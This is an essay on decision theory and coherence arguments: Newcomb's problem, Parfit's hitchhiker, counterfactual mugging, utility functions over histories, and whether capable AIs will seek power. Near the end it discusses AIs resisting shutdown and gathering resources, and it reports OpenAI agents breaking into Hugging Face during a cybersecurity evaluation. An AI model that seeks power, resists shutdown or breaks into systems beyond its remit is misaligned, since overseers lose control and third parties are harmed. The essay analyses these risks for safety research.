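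Evidential decision theory recommends the act the agent would be happiest to learn she had performed. Taking only B is strong evidence that B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. B is already full or empty, so taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 either way. A causal agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with only $1,000.

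Functional decision theory is Yudkowsky and Soares's version of logical decision theory. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would be best. The predictor used an accurate model of that procedure, so when she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction, and she therefore takes only B.

Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, but the theories disagree about other cases. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions.

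### The hitchhiker in the city

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this once they arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent will pay, and she leaves behind anyone she expects to refuse. If being alive is worth 1,000,000 and being dead 0, the two dispositions are worth:

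Disposed to pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010

Disposed not to pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The driver doesn't need to be nearly so perceptive. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, being disposed to pay is better when her accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a driver who wrongly trusts three refusers in ten and counts death as −1,000,000, so the expected value of refusing is 0.7 × −1,000,000 = −700,000.

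Any agent in the desert who wants to live therefore has reason to be disposed to pay. The theories differ about what she should do once she reaches the city.

A causal agent refuses to pay, because paying can't cause a lift that she has already had. An evidential agent also refuses. She took only one box in Newcomb's problem, where she didn't know whether it was full, but she already knows that the driver rescued her. Paying would give her no further evidence about the rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee in the desert that they would refuse, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

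A functional agent pays the driver when she reaches the city. She asks what her procedure should output in that situation. Because the driver's judgment depended on that output, she compares the expected value of paying, 989,010, with that of refusing, 10,000, even though she can see that she is safe.

This means comparing her actual situation with one in which she is probably dead, which looks odd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she would have bound herself to pay if she could, and that agents who predictably act as if they had bound themselves get more of what they want. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance to an act that would later be irrational.

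### What the hitchhiker wants

The commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* who said that agents rank whole worlds cited the hitchhiker as an agent who has a preference about the past and can still influence it by a decision. If functional decision theory is right, the agent does influence the past in a sense, because whether the driver stopped hours ago depended on what the agent's procedure outputs in the city.

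Paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't clearly show a preference about the past. The rescued agent values being alive now, and she is alive because the driver stopped. Suppose her utility function covers only the final state and assigns 1,000,000 to being alive and 1 to each dollar. She is then a pure consequentialist in Byrnes's sense, and she still pays if she uses functional decision theory. She is glad of the rescue in the way that someone who cares only about her present health is glad she was vaccinated.

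Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem makes this easier to see. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind after seeing that both were full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving A is exactly equivalent to paying the driver, though this case involves no rescue, gratitude or promise. The functional agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see because she wants money, and she does not need to care about the past for its own sake.

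To test whether the hitchhiker cares only about the final state, suppose another traveller would have picked her up for free if the driver had left her, and she would have reached the city in the same condition. Being disposed to pay is now worth 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 999,010, and being disposed to refuse is worth 1,000,000. If she cares only about the final state, she refuses. Being disposed to pay lowers her expected payoff by 990 and raises her chance of travelling with the first driver by 0.98, so paying is worthwhile only if she values having travelled with him for its own sake at more than about 990 / 0.98 ≈ 1,010.

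A causal agent can also pay in the original case, if she values keeping her word at more than $1,000. The driver sees that she is honest and takes her to the city. When she pays, she acts on a preference about the past, because she has already made the promise. So we can't tell from the payment alone whether the hitchhiker follows an unusual decision theory or simply values keeping promises.

### Betting on the past

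The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case that connects a choice with the past without a predictor. It appears as "Betting on the Past" in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Alice two bets on it:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | she wins $10 | she loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | she wins $1 | she loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2 now. Alice believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including her choice. She also believes that she chooses freely, at least in that it makes sense for her to deliberate.

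If Alice gives P a probability of q, and her choice makes no difference to it, Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1. Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever q is, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is wrong.

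*Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out the same argument in more detail, with P referring to the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC. It acknowledges that the bet resembles a Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, in which many thoughtful people would still take both boxes, but reports that everyone who heard about the bet, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. This informal poll is weak support for rejecting causal decision theory, because the causal theorists who were polled denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

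Part of the dispute concerns what Alice should imagine when she considers an alternative. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that if the past and the laws settle that she takes Bet 2, any world in which she takes Bet 1 must have a different past or different laws. Causal theorists who follow the philosopher David Lewis keep the past as it was and imagine a tiny violation of the laws just before the choice. Ahmed instead thinks of a decision as a choice between worlds whose pasts differed all along. These differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but Alice has money at stake on them.

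A defender of causal decision theory could also say that Alice's choice does cause the past state. On one account, a cause is anything an agent can use to control something else, so if Alice can secure a past state by choosing Bet 2, her choice causes it. *Causal Decision Theory is false* replies that our acts would then affect the distant past all the time, and doubts that the account is still a theory of causation.

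### A wish in place of the money

Alice's bet has the same limitation as the hitchhiker case, because she wants money and will receive it after she chooses. How Bob settles the bet is also a problem. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Bob could find out whether P was true by watching which bet Alice takes. Her winnings would then depend on her act, which she does control, and even a causal agent would take Bet 2.

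Schwarz therefore prefers a version without money, which he credits to Ahmed. Let D be the proposition that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with the deterministic laws Alice believes in, entails that she will now lower her hand. Alice strongly wishes D to be true, for its own sake. She also enjoys raising her hand. If D is worth 10 to her and raising her hand is worth 1, her options are:

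| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | 11 | 1 |
| She lowers her hand | 10 | 0 |

A causal agent raises her hand, since that is better by 1 whether or not D is true. An evidential agent who is certain of the laws ignores the two cells that the laws rule out. She expects 10 if she lowers her hand and 1 if she raises it, so she lowers it. Her choice is entirely for the sake of the past, because she gives up something she enjoys so that the world will have been a certain way 10,000 years ago, and she gets nothing for it later.

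Whether the choice is sensible is less clear. Schwarz compares D to a prediction in Newcomb's problem. D would be good news, but she doesn't bring it about by lowering her hand, and nobody could praise her for bringing it about. He also considers Cian Dorr's argument that, in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if we had acted differently, even though our acts don't cause the past. On a version of causal decision theory built on that idea, she should lower her hand. Schwarz is inclined to think there is no fact about what she should do.

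What functional decision theory recommends is also unclear. The particles of 10,000 years ago weren't a model of Alice's decision procedure, so the theory might treat them like the lesion. But D is partly about what their arrangement entails, which includes her procedure's output. In a forum discussion of the bet, one participant argued that Alice can make P true without changing yesterday's world, much as a program determines its result without changing its code. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out which facts depend on an agent's procedure.

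Bringing back a predictor avoids this difficulty. Suppose that in 1900 a predictor worked out, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether Nora would drop a certain coin down a drain today. If the predictor expected Nora to drop it, she had a prisoner released. Otherwise he died in jail. Nora knows about the arrangement but not what happened to the prisoner, and no other trace of it survives. She values the coin at 1 and the prisoner's having gone free at 10.

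Evidential and functional agents value dropping the coin at 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 and keeping it at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so they drop it. A causal agent keeps it, because the prisoner has already either been released or not, and dropping the coin can't change that.

If Nora cared only about how the world is from tomorrow onwards, she would keep the coin under all three theories, because dropping it makes nothing better from then on. She would drop it only if she both had a preference about the past and followed a decision theory that connects the past with her choice.

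### Whether decision theory is a separate matter

Yudkowsky and Soares support Byrnes's reply to the commenter, that decision theory only tells us how to fulfil desires we already have. They write the expected utility of an act a in a form that all three theories share:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o occurs on the supposition that the agent does a. The theories disagree about how to make that supposition, but each can use the same utility function U. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce's remark that decision theories are not "competing theories of value".

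So functional decision theory can't give an agent a preference about the past. Nora has to care about the prisoner already. Byrnes's reply therefore shows that the hitchhiker's payment is no evidence against his account of consequentialist preferences, because paying makes sense for someone who wants only to be alive and have money.

The commenter answered with the broader notion of a consequence, which includes anything that depends on the output of the agent's procedure. This matters because a decision theory can determine which desires make a difference. Suppose again that an agent's utility is the sum of a past part g and a future part, and let P(a ↪ p) be the probability of a past p on the supposition that she does a. The past part contributes this much to the difference between acts a and b:

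Σ [P(a ↪ p) − P(b ↪ p)] × g(p)

For a causal agent, the supposition doesn't change the probability of any past, so every term in the sum is zero and g has no effect on the choice. If Nora is a functional agent, the sum is (0.99 − 0.01) × 10 = 9.8, far more than the coin is worth, so the wish about the prisoner determines her choice.

The commenter's answer shows that if logical decision theory is correct, preferences about consequences need not be about later events, because the prisoner's release in 1900 is a consequence of Nora's choice. Byrnes can still use "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after an action, because he defines the term by time. But he can't defend that definition by saying that only later events can depend on what an agent decides. The commenter's answer also doesn't show that any particular agent has preferences like Nora's, which would take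 evidence about the agent.

### Paying for what did not happen

Nora doesn't know whether the prisoner went free, but the agent in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) knows that the good outcome did not happen. The game is the one in Dai's first example, except that Omega asks for the $100 on tails and would have paid the $10,000 on heads if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100. The agent hears about the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

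Before the toss, being disposed to pay gains her $4,950 on average, but afterwards paying only loses her $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, whereas updateless decision theory recommends paying. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory. It adds that a full account would have to explain what follows from logically impossible suppositions, such as a procedure giving an output that it does not in fact give.

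Unlike the hitchhiker, who paid after she was actually rescued, the agent who pays Omega gets nothing. She doesn't improve the past either, since the coin landed tails whatever she does. She pays for the sake of a possible world that she knows isn't the actual one. Like Dai's AI, she may care only about her final balance in each history, so the case doesn't support the claim that agents care about the past. But it does support ranking whole worlds, because she has to keep giving weight to the heads world after learning that it isn't real.

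How much weight she gives it depends on what she expected beforehand. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950(1 − p), and being disposed to refuse is worth $10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent would base her decision on that original probability, even after she meets Omega.

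Desires are harder to separate from decision theory here. A participant in another discussion thought an agent could have consistent values without caring about her counterfactual selves, the people she would have been if things had gone differently. On that view, refusing to pay reflects what the agent wants rather than a mistake about how to get it.

One reply uses a symmetrical game in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who cares about her counterfactual selves gains $9,900 either way, while an agent who doesn't care about them gains nothing. This is a good reason to become someone who pays before playing such a game, even for an agent who cares only about the actual world. But it doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where the coin has already landed tails and an agent who refuses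 is $100 better off in the actual world.

In another commenter's more familiar case, two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you for $100 and picks the loser. When he asks for his money back, most people would probably feel that they owe it to him because of what he did for them. A causal agent who cares about debts could therefore repay Bob and refuse Omega, who did nothing for her. An updateless agent who cared only about money, and would never see Bob again, would pay Omega. She would repay Bob only if he would not have bought the ticket without expecting her to repay him.

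## What coherence arguments show once whole histories can be valued

An agent that pays Omega $100 after losing the toss looks to an onlooker as if it is wasting money. Coherence arguments are meant to identify agents that really are wasting something, because their choices fit no utility function. Yudkowsky and others have applied these arguments to advanced AI, since a very capable AI presumably wouldn't keep making mistakes that people could notice. But whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the agent's preferences are about. An agent that cares about whole histories may have good reason to make a payment that would be a waste if it cared only about final states.

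### Three swaps and a lost cent

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function over toppings fits these preferences, because u(onion) would have to be greater than itself. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when someone starts offering swaps.

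| Offer he accepts | Slice he now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | mushroom | 0 |
| pineapple instead, for one cent | pineapple | 1 cent |
| onion instead, free | onion | 1 cent |
| mushroom instead, free | mushroom | 1 cent |

The customer ends with the slice he started with but one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy does strictly better. The customer could have kept both his slice and his cent. In a later version with apples, bananas and cherries, Yudkowsky charges a cent for every trade, so each round costs three cents and a hundred rounds would cost $3.

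Any of the six consistent rankings of the toppings would have saved the customer the cent, so the argument doesn't determine which topping he should like best. But it assumes that he cares which slice he ends up with and how much money he has left, but not how he got there. Yudkowsky doesn't state this assumption, though it is fairly obvious from how he tells the story.

His other examples need similar assumptions. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples for nothing, provided, as Yudkowsky notes, that apples have some positive value to her. We must also assume that she didn't trade for the pleasure of haggling.

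In the hospital example, Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that Robert, the administrator, cares only about how many lives he saves. If Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver that will save one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Yudkowsky took the case from an experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the choice. They seem to have cared about how he made the decision as well as how many people lived. The theorem about Robert excludes the first concern by assumption.

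In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley raises the separate objection that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

### The customer who likes to see the waiter run

Byrnes's restaurant customer, who enjoys making a waiter run back and forth, could accept the same offers. Suppose he doesn't care about toppings, and each of the waiter's trips is worth 2 cents to him. Three swaps give him 6 cents' worth of enjoyment and cost him 1 cent, so he ends up 5 cents better off than if he had kept the first slice.

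His preferences are transitive and fit a utility function over histories, 2 × (number of trips) − (cents spent). An onlooker who saw only the swaps could not tell him from Yudkowsky's customer. But telling him he had lost a cent would be as odd as telling someone leaving a cinema that they had lost the price of the ticket.

One reader of the debate pointed out that an agent who keeps paying to go from A to B to C and back to A may want B at the first moment, C at the next and A at the one after. Such an agent doesn't need to enjoy the switching itself. A customer who wanted a different topping every ten minutes would accept all three swaps and get what he wanted each time.

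### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah generalised this point to every possible agent. Let π be any policy, so that π(h) is the action it takes after history h. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, and an agent that ever does anything else gets less. So every policy maximises the utility function defined from it this way. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always takes an action called "A". Nobody can exploit the robot, because it has no goal to frustrate. One commenter had already called this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

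The construction needs a small correction, which came from someone who had used it in an earlier paper. Suppose choosing Off in the four-step model ended the run at once, and π chose Off at step 1. It would earn 1 in total. Another agent could choose On, earning 0 at step 1, and then do whatever π would have done at steps 2, 3 and 4 if it had reached them. That agent would earn 3, so π would no longer be the best policy.

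The fix is to give no reward at any later step once an agent has departed from π. The other agent then gets 0, and π is best again. Shah replied that he had been assuming the run never ends, in which case the original version also works.

A critic of the twitching example suggested that the robot might try to gain control of resources, since it couldn't twitch if it broke down. Shah answered that the robot isn't trying to twitch. It might be a random number generator connected to motors, and if it breaks down, the utility function that describes it assigns a value of 1 to breaking down at that moment. He agreed that a superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. Fitting a utility function is therefore quite different from pursuing one. Even a stone fits one, because, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out,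 every object perfectly maximises a function that rewards exactly what the object causes.

Shah argued that "a superintelligent AI will maximise some utility function" doesn't imply "it will be dangerous". He didn't deny that AI is dangerous, and he thought people were likely to build AIs with goals, but he argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish the danger. Most of the theorem's conditions concern lotteries, so in a world with no uncertainty it requires little more than transitive preferences. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should hold in such a world too, but nobody would expect transitivity to imply disaster.

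On his account, the theorem shows how to describe choices compactly. The nine histories of the four-step model form 36 pairs, so listing which member of each pair an agent would choose takes 36 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the nine histories is enough. With lotteries there are infinitely many pairs, but nine numbers, which can take any values, still suffice to describe the choices of an agent that meets the conditions.

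### How finely to tell outcomes apart

Shah later found that the philosopher James Dreier had made the same point in 1996, as a problem about how finely to distinguish outcomes. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday, and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices are intransitive if each option counts as the same outcome whenever it is offered. If Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y count as different outcomes, and likewise for X and Z, the three choices are unrelated and violate no axiom. Dreier concluded that no behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences, and he worried that this made the axioms trivial.

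Savage's requirement that an outcome include everything that matters to the agent leads to the same difficulty. Nobody can list what matters to an agent without knowing its preferences, so an observer can excuse any apparent inconsistency by adding another detail to the outcomes.

Dreier's solution was to ask people whether they were distinguishing the outcomes. If Yudkowsky's customer says he doesn't care how a mushroom slice reached his table, he has made a mistake by his own account. Byrnes's customer would say that a slice brought after three trips is better than the same slice brought after one. This test seems sensible for people who answer honestly, but it uses evidence beyond their choices. It would help less with an AI whose reports about itself are unreliable.

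Dreier also thought it misleading to tell people to maximise expected utility, because people who obey the axioms already do so and people who violate them have no utility function to maximise.

### Replies that restrict what the agent cares about

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's essay and accepted the core of his argument, but doubted that Yudkowsky had made the claim it refutes. She read Yudkowsky as arguing that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

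Kosoy thought goal-directed agents were worth studying because they are both the main source of danger from AI and the most direct protection against it. Protecting people from a hostile AI would require sophisticated long-term plans, and she considered the ability to produce such plans goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, because it plans routes without pursuing a goal of its own. Kosoy replied that its programmers gave it a model of the world, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own.

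The conditional claim is easier to defend, but it establishes less. All the danger now comes from the assumption that the agent is goal-directed, and Kosoy agreed that knowing that such agents maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints. The claim also doesn't settle whether the utility function is over states or histories. An agent that plans carefully to keep the world in state x for at least two steps is goal-directed in any ordinary sense, and it maximises a utility function over histories.

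Another reviewer thought Shah had understated what coherence theorems show. The theorems connect a notion of resources with a notion of maximising utility, and the reviewer argued that they have real content once we specify the resources. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we can ask whether it spends that energy consistently, and it might not. Shah agreed for particular systems, where it is usually obvious what counts as a resource. He objected only to arguing from intelligence alone, without specifying the system's resources or goals.

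A third reader proposed that Yudkowsky had plainly meant preferences over states of the world. Shah replied that this assumption comes from an intuition about AI, not from the theorem. He also doubted that the assumption was restrictive enough unless the states were coarse, recording only the features people care about. More detailed states can include a record of the past.

### A theorem about final states

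Wentworth and Lorell (2024) adopt this restriction explicitly in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps in a world with no uncertainty. It sees the whole state at each step, and its action depends only on that state and the time. Only the final state has value. They show that under these conditions some policies are never optimal, unless every final state is equally good.

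Suppose the customer can swap any slice for any other for free at every step, and only his last slice counts. One policy is to keep whatever he has. If he keeps mushroom when he could have had pineapple or onion, then mushroom must be at least as good to him as both. He would also keep pineapple or onion if he had either, so each topping must be at least as good as the others, which makes all three equally good. The customer who swaps in a circle must also value all three equally, since he picks each topping in turn over the other two.

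The theorem treats these customers alike, which is slightly surprising because the one who keeps his slice never loses anything. If swapping took any effort, he would have a good reason to keep his slice, but the theorem excludes effort and any other losses along the way.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state the agent can reach next:

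V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum covers every state S′ that is reachable from S in one step. Suppose that two different states at one time both allow the agent to go to A or B, and that it goes to A from one and to B from the other. If its policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B and B at least as good as A. The final states it would reach from A and from B must therefore have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, then the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care how things end.

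The test is fairly lenient because the chain has to cover all the final states. In the four-step model, an agent might pick On and then alternate, going from x to y and from y to x. Its choices imply that x and y are equally good final states. Because it also picks On over Off, its choices are consistent with a value of 1 for x and y and 0 for off. Under the theorem, it would count as a coherent agent that wants the world not to be off, even if it actually enjoys variety.

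Wentworth and Lorell emphasise that their proof involves no trader or swindler, since the choices arise from the world. This matters because a common reply to the pizza example is that nobody goes around offering such swaps, and that a sensible person would soon stop accepting them. If a policy is only approximately optimal, inconsistent choices still imply that two values are close, instead of equal. The proof fails, however, when there is uncertainty about the current state.

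Wentworth and Lorell also make clear that their result depends on having no rewards along the way. If each step can carry any reward, then any policy is optimal for some rewards, as in Shah's construction. They compare this to electric fields. Charges placed freely can produce any field, but in a region without charges the field must satisfy strict equations. Similarly, coherence constrains an agent when nothing it cares about is happening.

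According to a discussion in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the theorem extends to an agent that values the state at one intermediate time as well as the final state, provided that long stretches without reward remain. For example, an AI that wants a signature on the first morning and a bridge standing in five years could still be badly incoherent during the years in between.

The commenter then tested what happens if states record their history. A visitor can enter a hall by the front door or the side door and then go to prize room A or B. If only the rooms matter, it is inconsistent to choose A after entering by the front and B after entering by the side, unless the rooms are equally good. But suppose that walking straight ahead adds 3 to the value of a history, and that A is straight ahead from the front door and B from the side door. If the rooms differ in value by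 less than 3, the visitor should choose A from the front door and B from the side door. "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are now different final states, so the paths never meet and the theorem does not rule out this pair of choices.

Byrnes had noticed the same gap. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, then every path is the best way to reach its end state. But he thought that many paths in the real world do lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure.

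The theorem is a good answer to anyone who thinks coherence arguments are always empty. One commenter objected that it assumes what the argument about AI needs. On this view, people defend the uncontroversial claim that every capable agent fits some utility function, then act as if they had shown that the agent pursues resources. Wentworth replied that he had moved away from talking about resources, and now claimed that an agent that carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximised a utility function over things far away from it. Byrnes had a simpler version, which was to say that systems with preferences about the distant future are frightening, and then discuss whether anyone is likely to build one.

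### Whether complicated preferences fit in a machine

One can also restrict the utility functions by size. The commenter who corrected Shah's construction also argued that most policies over histories are too large to exist. A machine that receives one yes-or-no signal each second could receive 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) different sequences in five minutes. A table listing an arbitrary response to each would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so any AI that people build must follow a more compact rule.

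Shah answered with the twitching robot, a very compact machine that shows a simple policy need not pursue any goal. He still thought the general point had some force, and he had already suggested that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would probably have a simple one and pursue a goal.

A more technical version appeared under Wentworth and Lorell's post. The complexity of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters only up to a point, because a computer that uses language 1 can first read a translator of length c for language 2:

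K₁(f) ≤ K₂(f) + c.

The commenter claimed that if we rewrite a rule-following policy as a utility function over histories of the universe, the function's shortest description will be about 2^(10⁸⁰) long. A language that could describe the function briefly would need an equally large translator, so no physical machine could use that language.

The other participant was unconvinced and replied that a function that is simple in one language can be much more complex in another, even when a short translator exists between them. The participant also argued that a rock drifting through space already behaves in a way that fits some garbled function over histories, so either that function is much shorter than the commenter supposed or the commenter's argument rules out the existence of rocks.

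Shah's construction gives a more direct answer. To compute U(h, a), a machine runs the policy on h and checks whether the result is a. The function's program is therefore only about a line longer than the policy's, so if the policy fits in a machine, the function does too. Preferences such as "never tell a lie" and "make the waiter run" are also short in any language that can describe lies and waiters. A limit on size therefore rules out the giant tables but gives no reason to expect preferences about final states in particular.

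### Coherence as a pressure

Shah's case, in the careful version Grace wrote for the research group AI Impacts, is that some behaviour is harmless, so if every behaviour counts as coherent, coherence can't imply danger. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. She thought they still apply to an agent that already has goals in a weak sense. Such an agent can see that it is losing by its own standards, which gives it a reason to become more consistent.

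AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but suggests that more coherent agents will probably seem more goal-directed. This may get some support from one writer's impression that people become more coherent over time, and that slightly inconsistent people don't respond by becoming indifferent to everything.

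This seems right about Yudkowsky's customer, who will save money if he notices what he is doing, but Byrnes's customer has no mistake to correct. A critic of Grace raised a related problem: if we can only infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, Shah's construction applies again, and an agent that seems inconsistent may already have everything it wants.

Even where the pressure exists, it needn't push an agent towards caring only about final states. Consider again the AI that wants both a finished bridge and the builders' agreement. Suppose it waits three days for one signature and skips another to save one day. It could have skipped the first and waited for the second, and so saved two days with the same number of signatures. A more coherent AI would wait up to some fixed number of days for each signature and no longer. It would finish its bridges sooner without caring any less about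 agreement.

### Yudkowsky's answer and the missing premise

In a 2026 reply under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky said he thought Shah's objection missed what the original argument was about. He wrote after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, an incident that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in August.

His argument starts with the apples, bananas and cherries, but then turns to how agents come to exist. He argued that strategies that run in circles will get worse grades in almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes. Evolution selects organisms in a similar way, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent can have an "infinite preference" for histories that contain circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences. He used the Hugging Face attack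 as an example, arguing that the agents would have been too incoherent to carry it out if training had produced arbitrary preferences about each small step.

Byrnes answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and this needs a reason. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will seek power, resist shutdown and so on. Shah's point was that the argument needs the first part, because some desires don't lead to such behaviour however competently an agent satisfies them. Byrnes gave the example of a desire to act at random and ignore the future.

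Byrnes agreed that Yudkowsky's remark about training was a good way to supply the first part. Developers already train AIs by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. But that is a claim about developers and training methods, which coherence doesn't establish. Byrnes still suspected that Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed it in his earlier writings. Byrnes very strongly expected that powerful AIs would, by default, care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thought the missing premise mattered because no theorem guarantees it, which leaves an opening for people trying to make AI safe.

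Byrnes is right about the structure of the argument, and Yudkowsky's reply is strongest against the extreme preferences it mentions. An agent that would go in circles for ever will fail nearly every task, so training will select against it. But one that slightly prefers to ask before it acts may perform almost as well as one without that preference, and a grader that checks only the result will have little to penalise. How often such mild preferences survive training is an empirical question.

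Part of the remaining dispute was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant said the term had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training, and that critics kept defining it narrowly enough to make it easy to attack. Byrnes thought people had consistently used it for the claim that effective agents act like utility maximisers, and never for predictions about what AI developers will do. He added that one can derive goal-directed behaviour by defining "better" as "better at bringing about future outcomes", but that this makes the derivation partly circular.

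To show how much the premise matters, Byrnes imagined a pretend stock market in a class of badly behaved teenagers. They want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 and 666, and don't care how much play money they have at the end of the lesson. So the market would be full of easy opportunities for profit that nobody would take.

The other participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of money. Whoever happened to trade more consistently would then dominate the market, so markets push towards coherence even if nobody in them wants it. Byrnes answered that, for AI, the dispute is about whether agents care almost only about outcomes.

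The reply is correct about a market that runs long enough. A pupil who starts with $1,000 and loses $50 a day to keep a price at 666 will be broke in 20 days, and the price will then depend on the other pupils. But the pressure comes from the rule that pupils can't trade without money, and would disappear if the teacher handed out a fresh $1,000 every morning. Even after losing her money, the pupil still wants the price to show 666, and would pay for it again if she could.

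## Whether agents that value histories still seek power

A pupil who wants the price to show 666 needs play money to keep it there, so even an odd preference can give someone a reason to gather resources. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't require sensible goals, but it may depend on what the goals are about. Byrnes thinks preferences about things other than the distant future weaken it. The reader who called preferences over histories "the purest form of consequentialism" thought they would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states, citing the AI researcher Alex Turner.

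### Counting in the four-step model

In the four-step model, On keeps the agent's options open and Off gives them up. Suppose we know what the agent's preferences range over but nothing else about them. We can model this by drawing each object's utility independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and every object is equally likely to be the best. On is the right first step whenever the agent can reach the best object only by choosing On.

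If the agent values final states, On is best 2/3 of the time, because the agent needs On to reach two of the three. Eight of the nine histories start with On, so if the agent values histories instead, On is best 8/9 of the time.

The agent might also care about its own actions. Suppose it presses one of two buttons at each of four steps, and keeps pressing after Off, when the buttons do nothing. This gives 2⁴ = 16 action sequences. Eight start with Off, and each of these now has its own utility, even though they all have the same effect on the world. The other eight start with On, so On is best 8/16 = 1/2 of the time.

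| Utilities drawn over | Reachable by Off | Reachable by On | On is best | Average best value after Off | Average best value after On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Histories | 1 | 8 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Action sequences | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

The last two columns show how much the agent would gain from On, which can't be worked out from the frequency alone. They use the fact that the highest of n uniform random draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). The average gain is about 0.17 for final states, 0.39 for histories and zero for action sequences.

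A fraction of 1/2 means that agents with random utilities over action sequences show no overall tendency to pick On or avoid it, though half of them still pick it.

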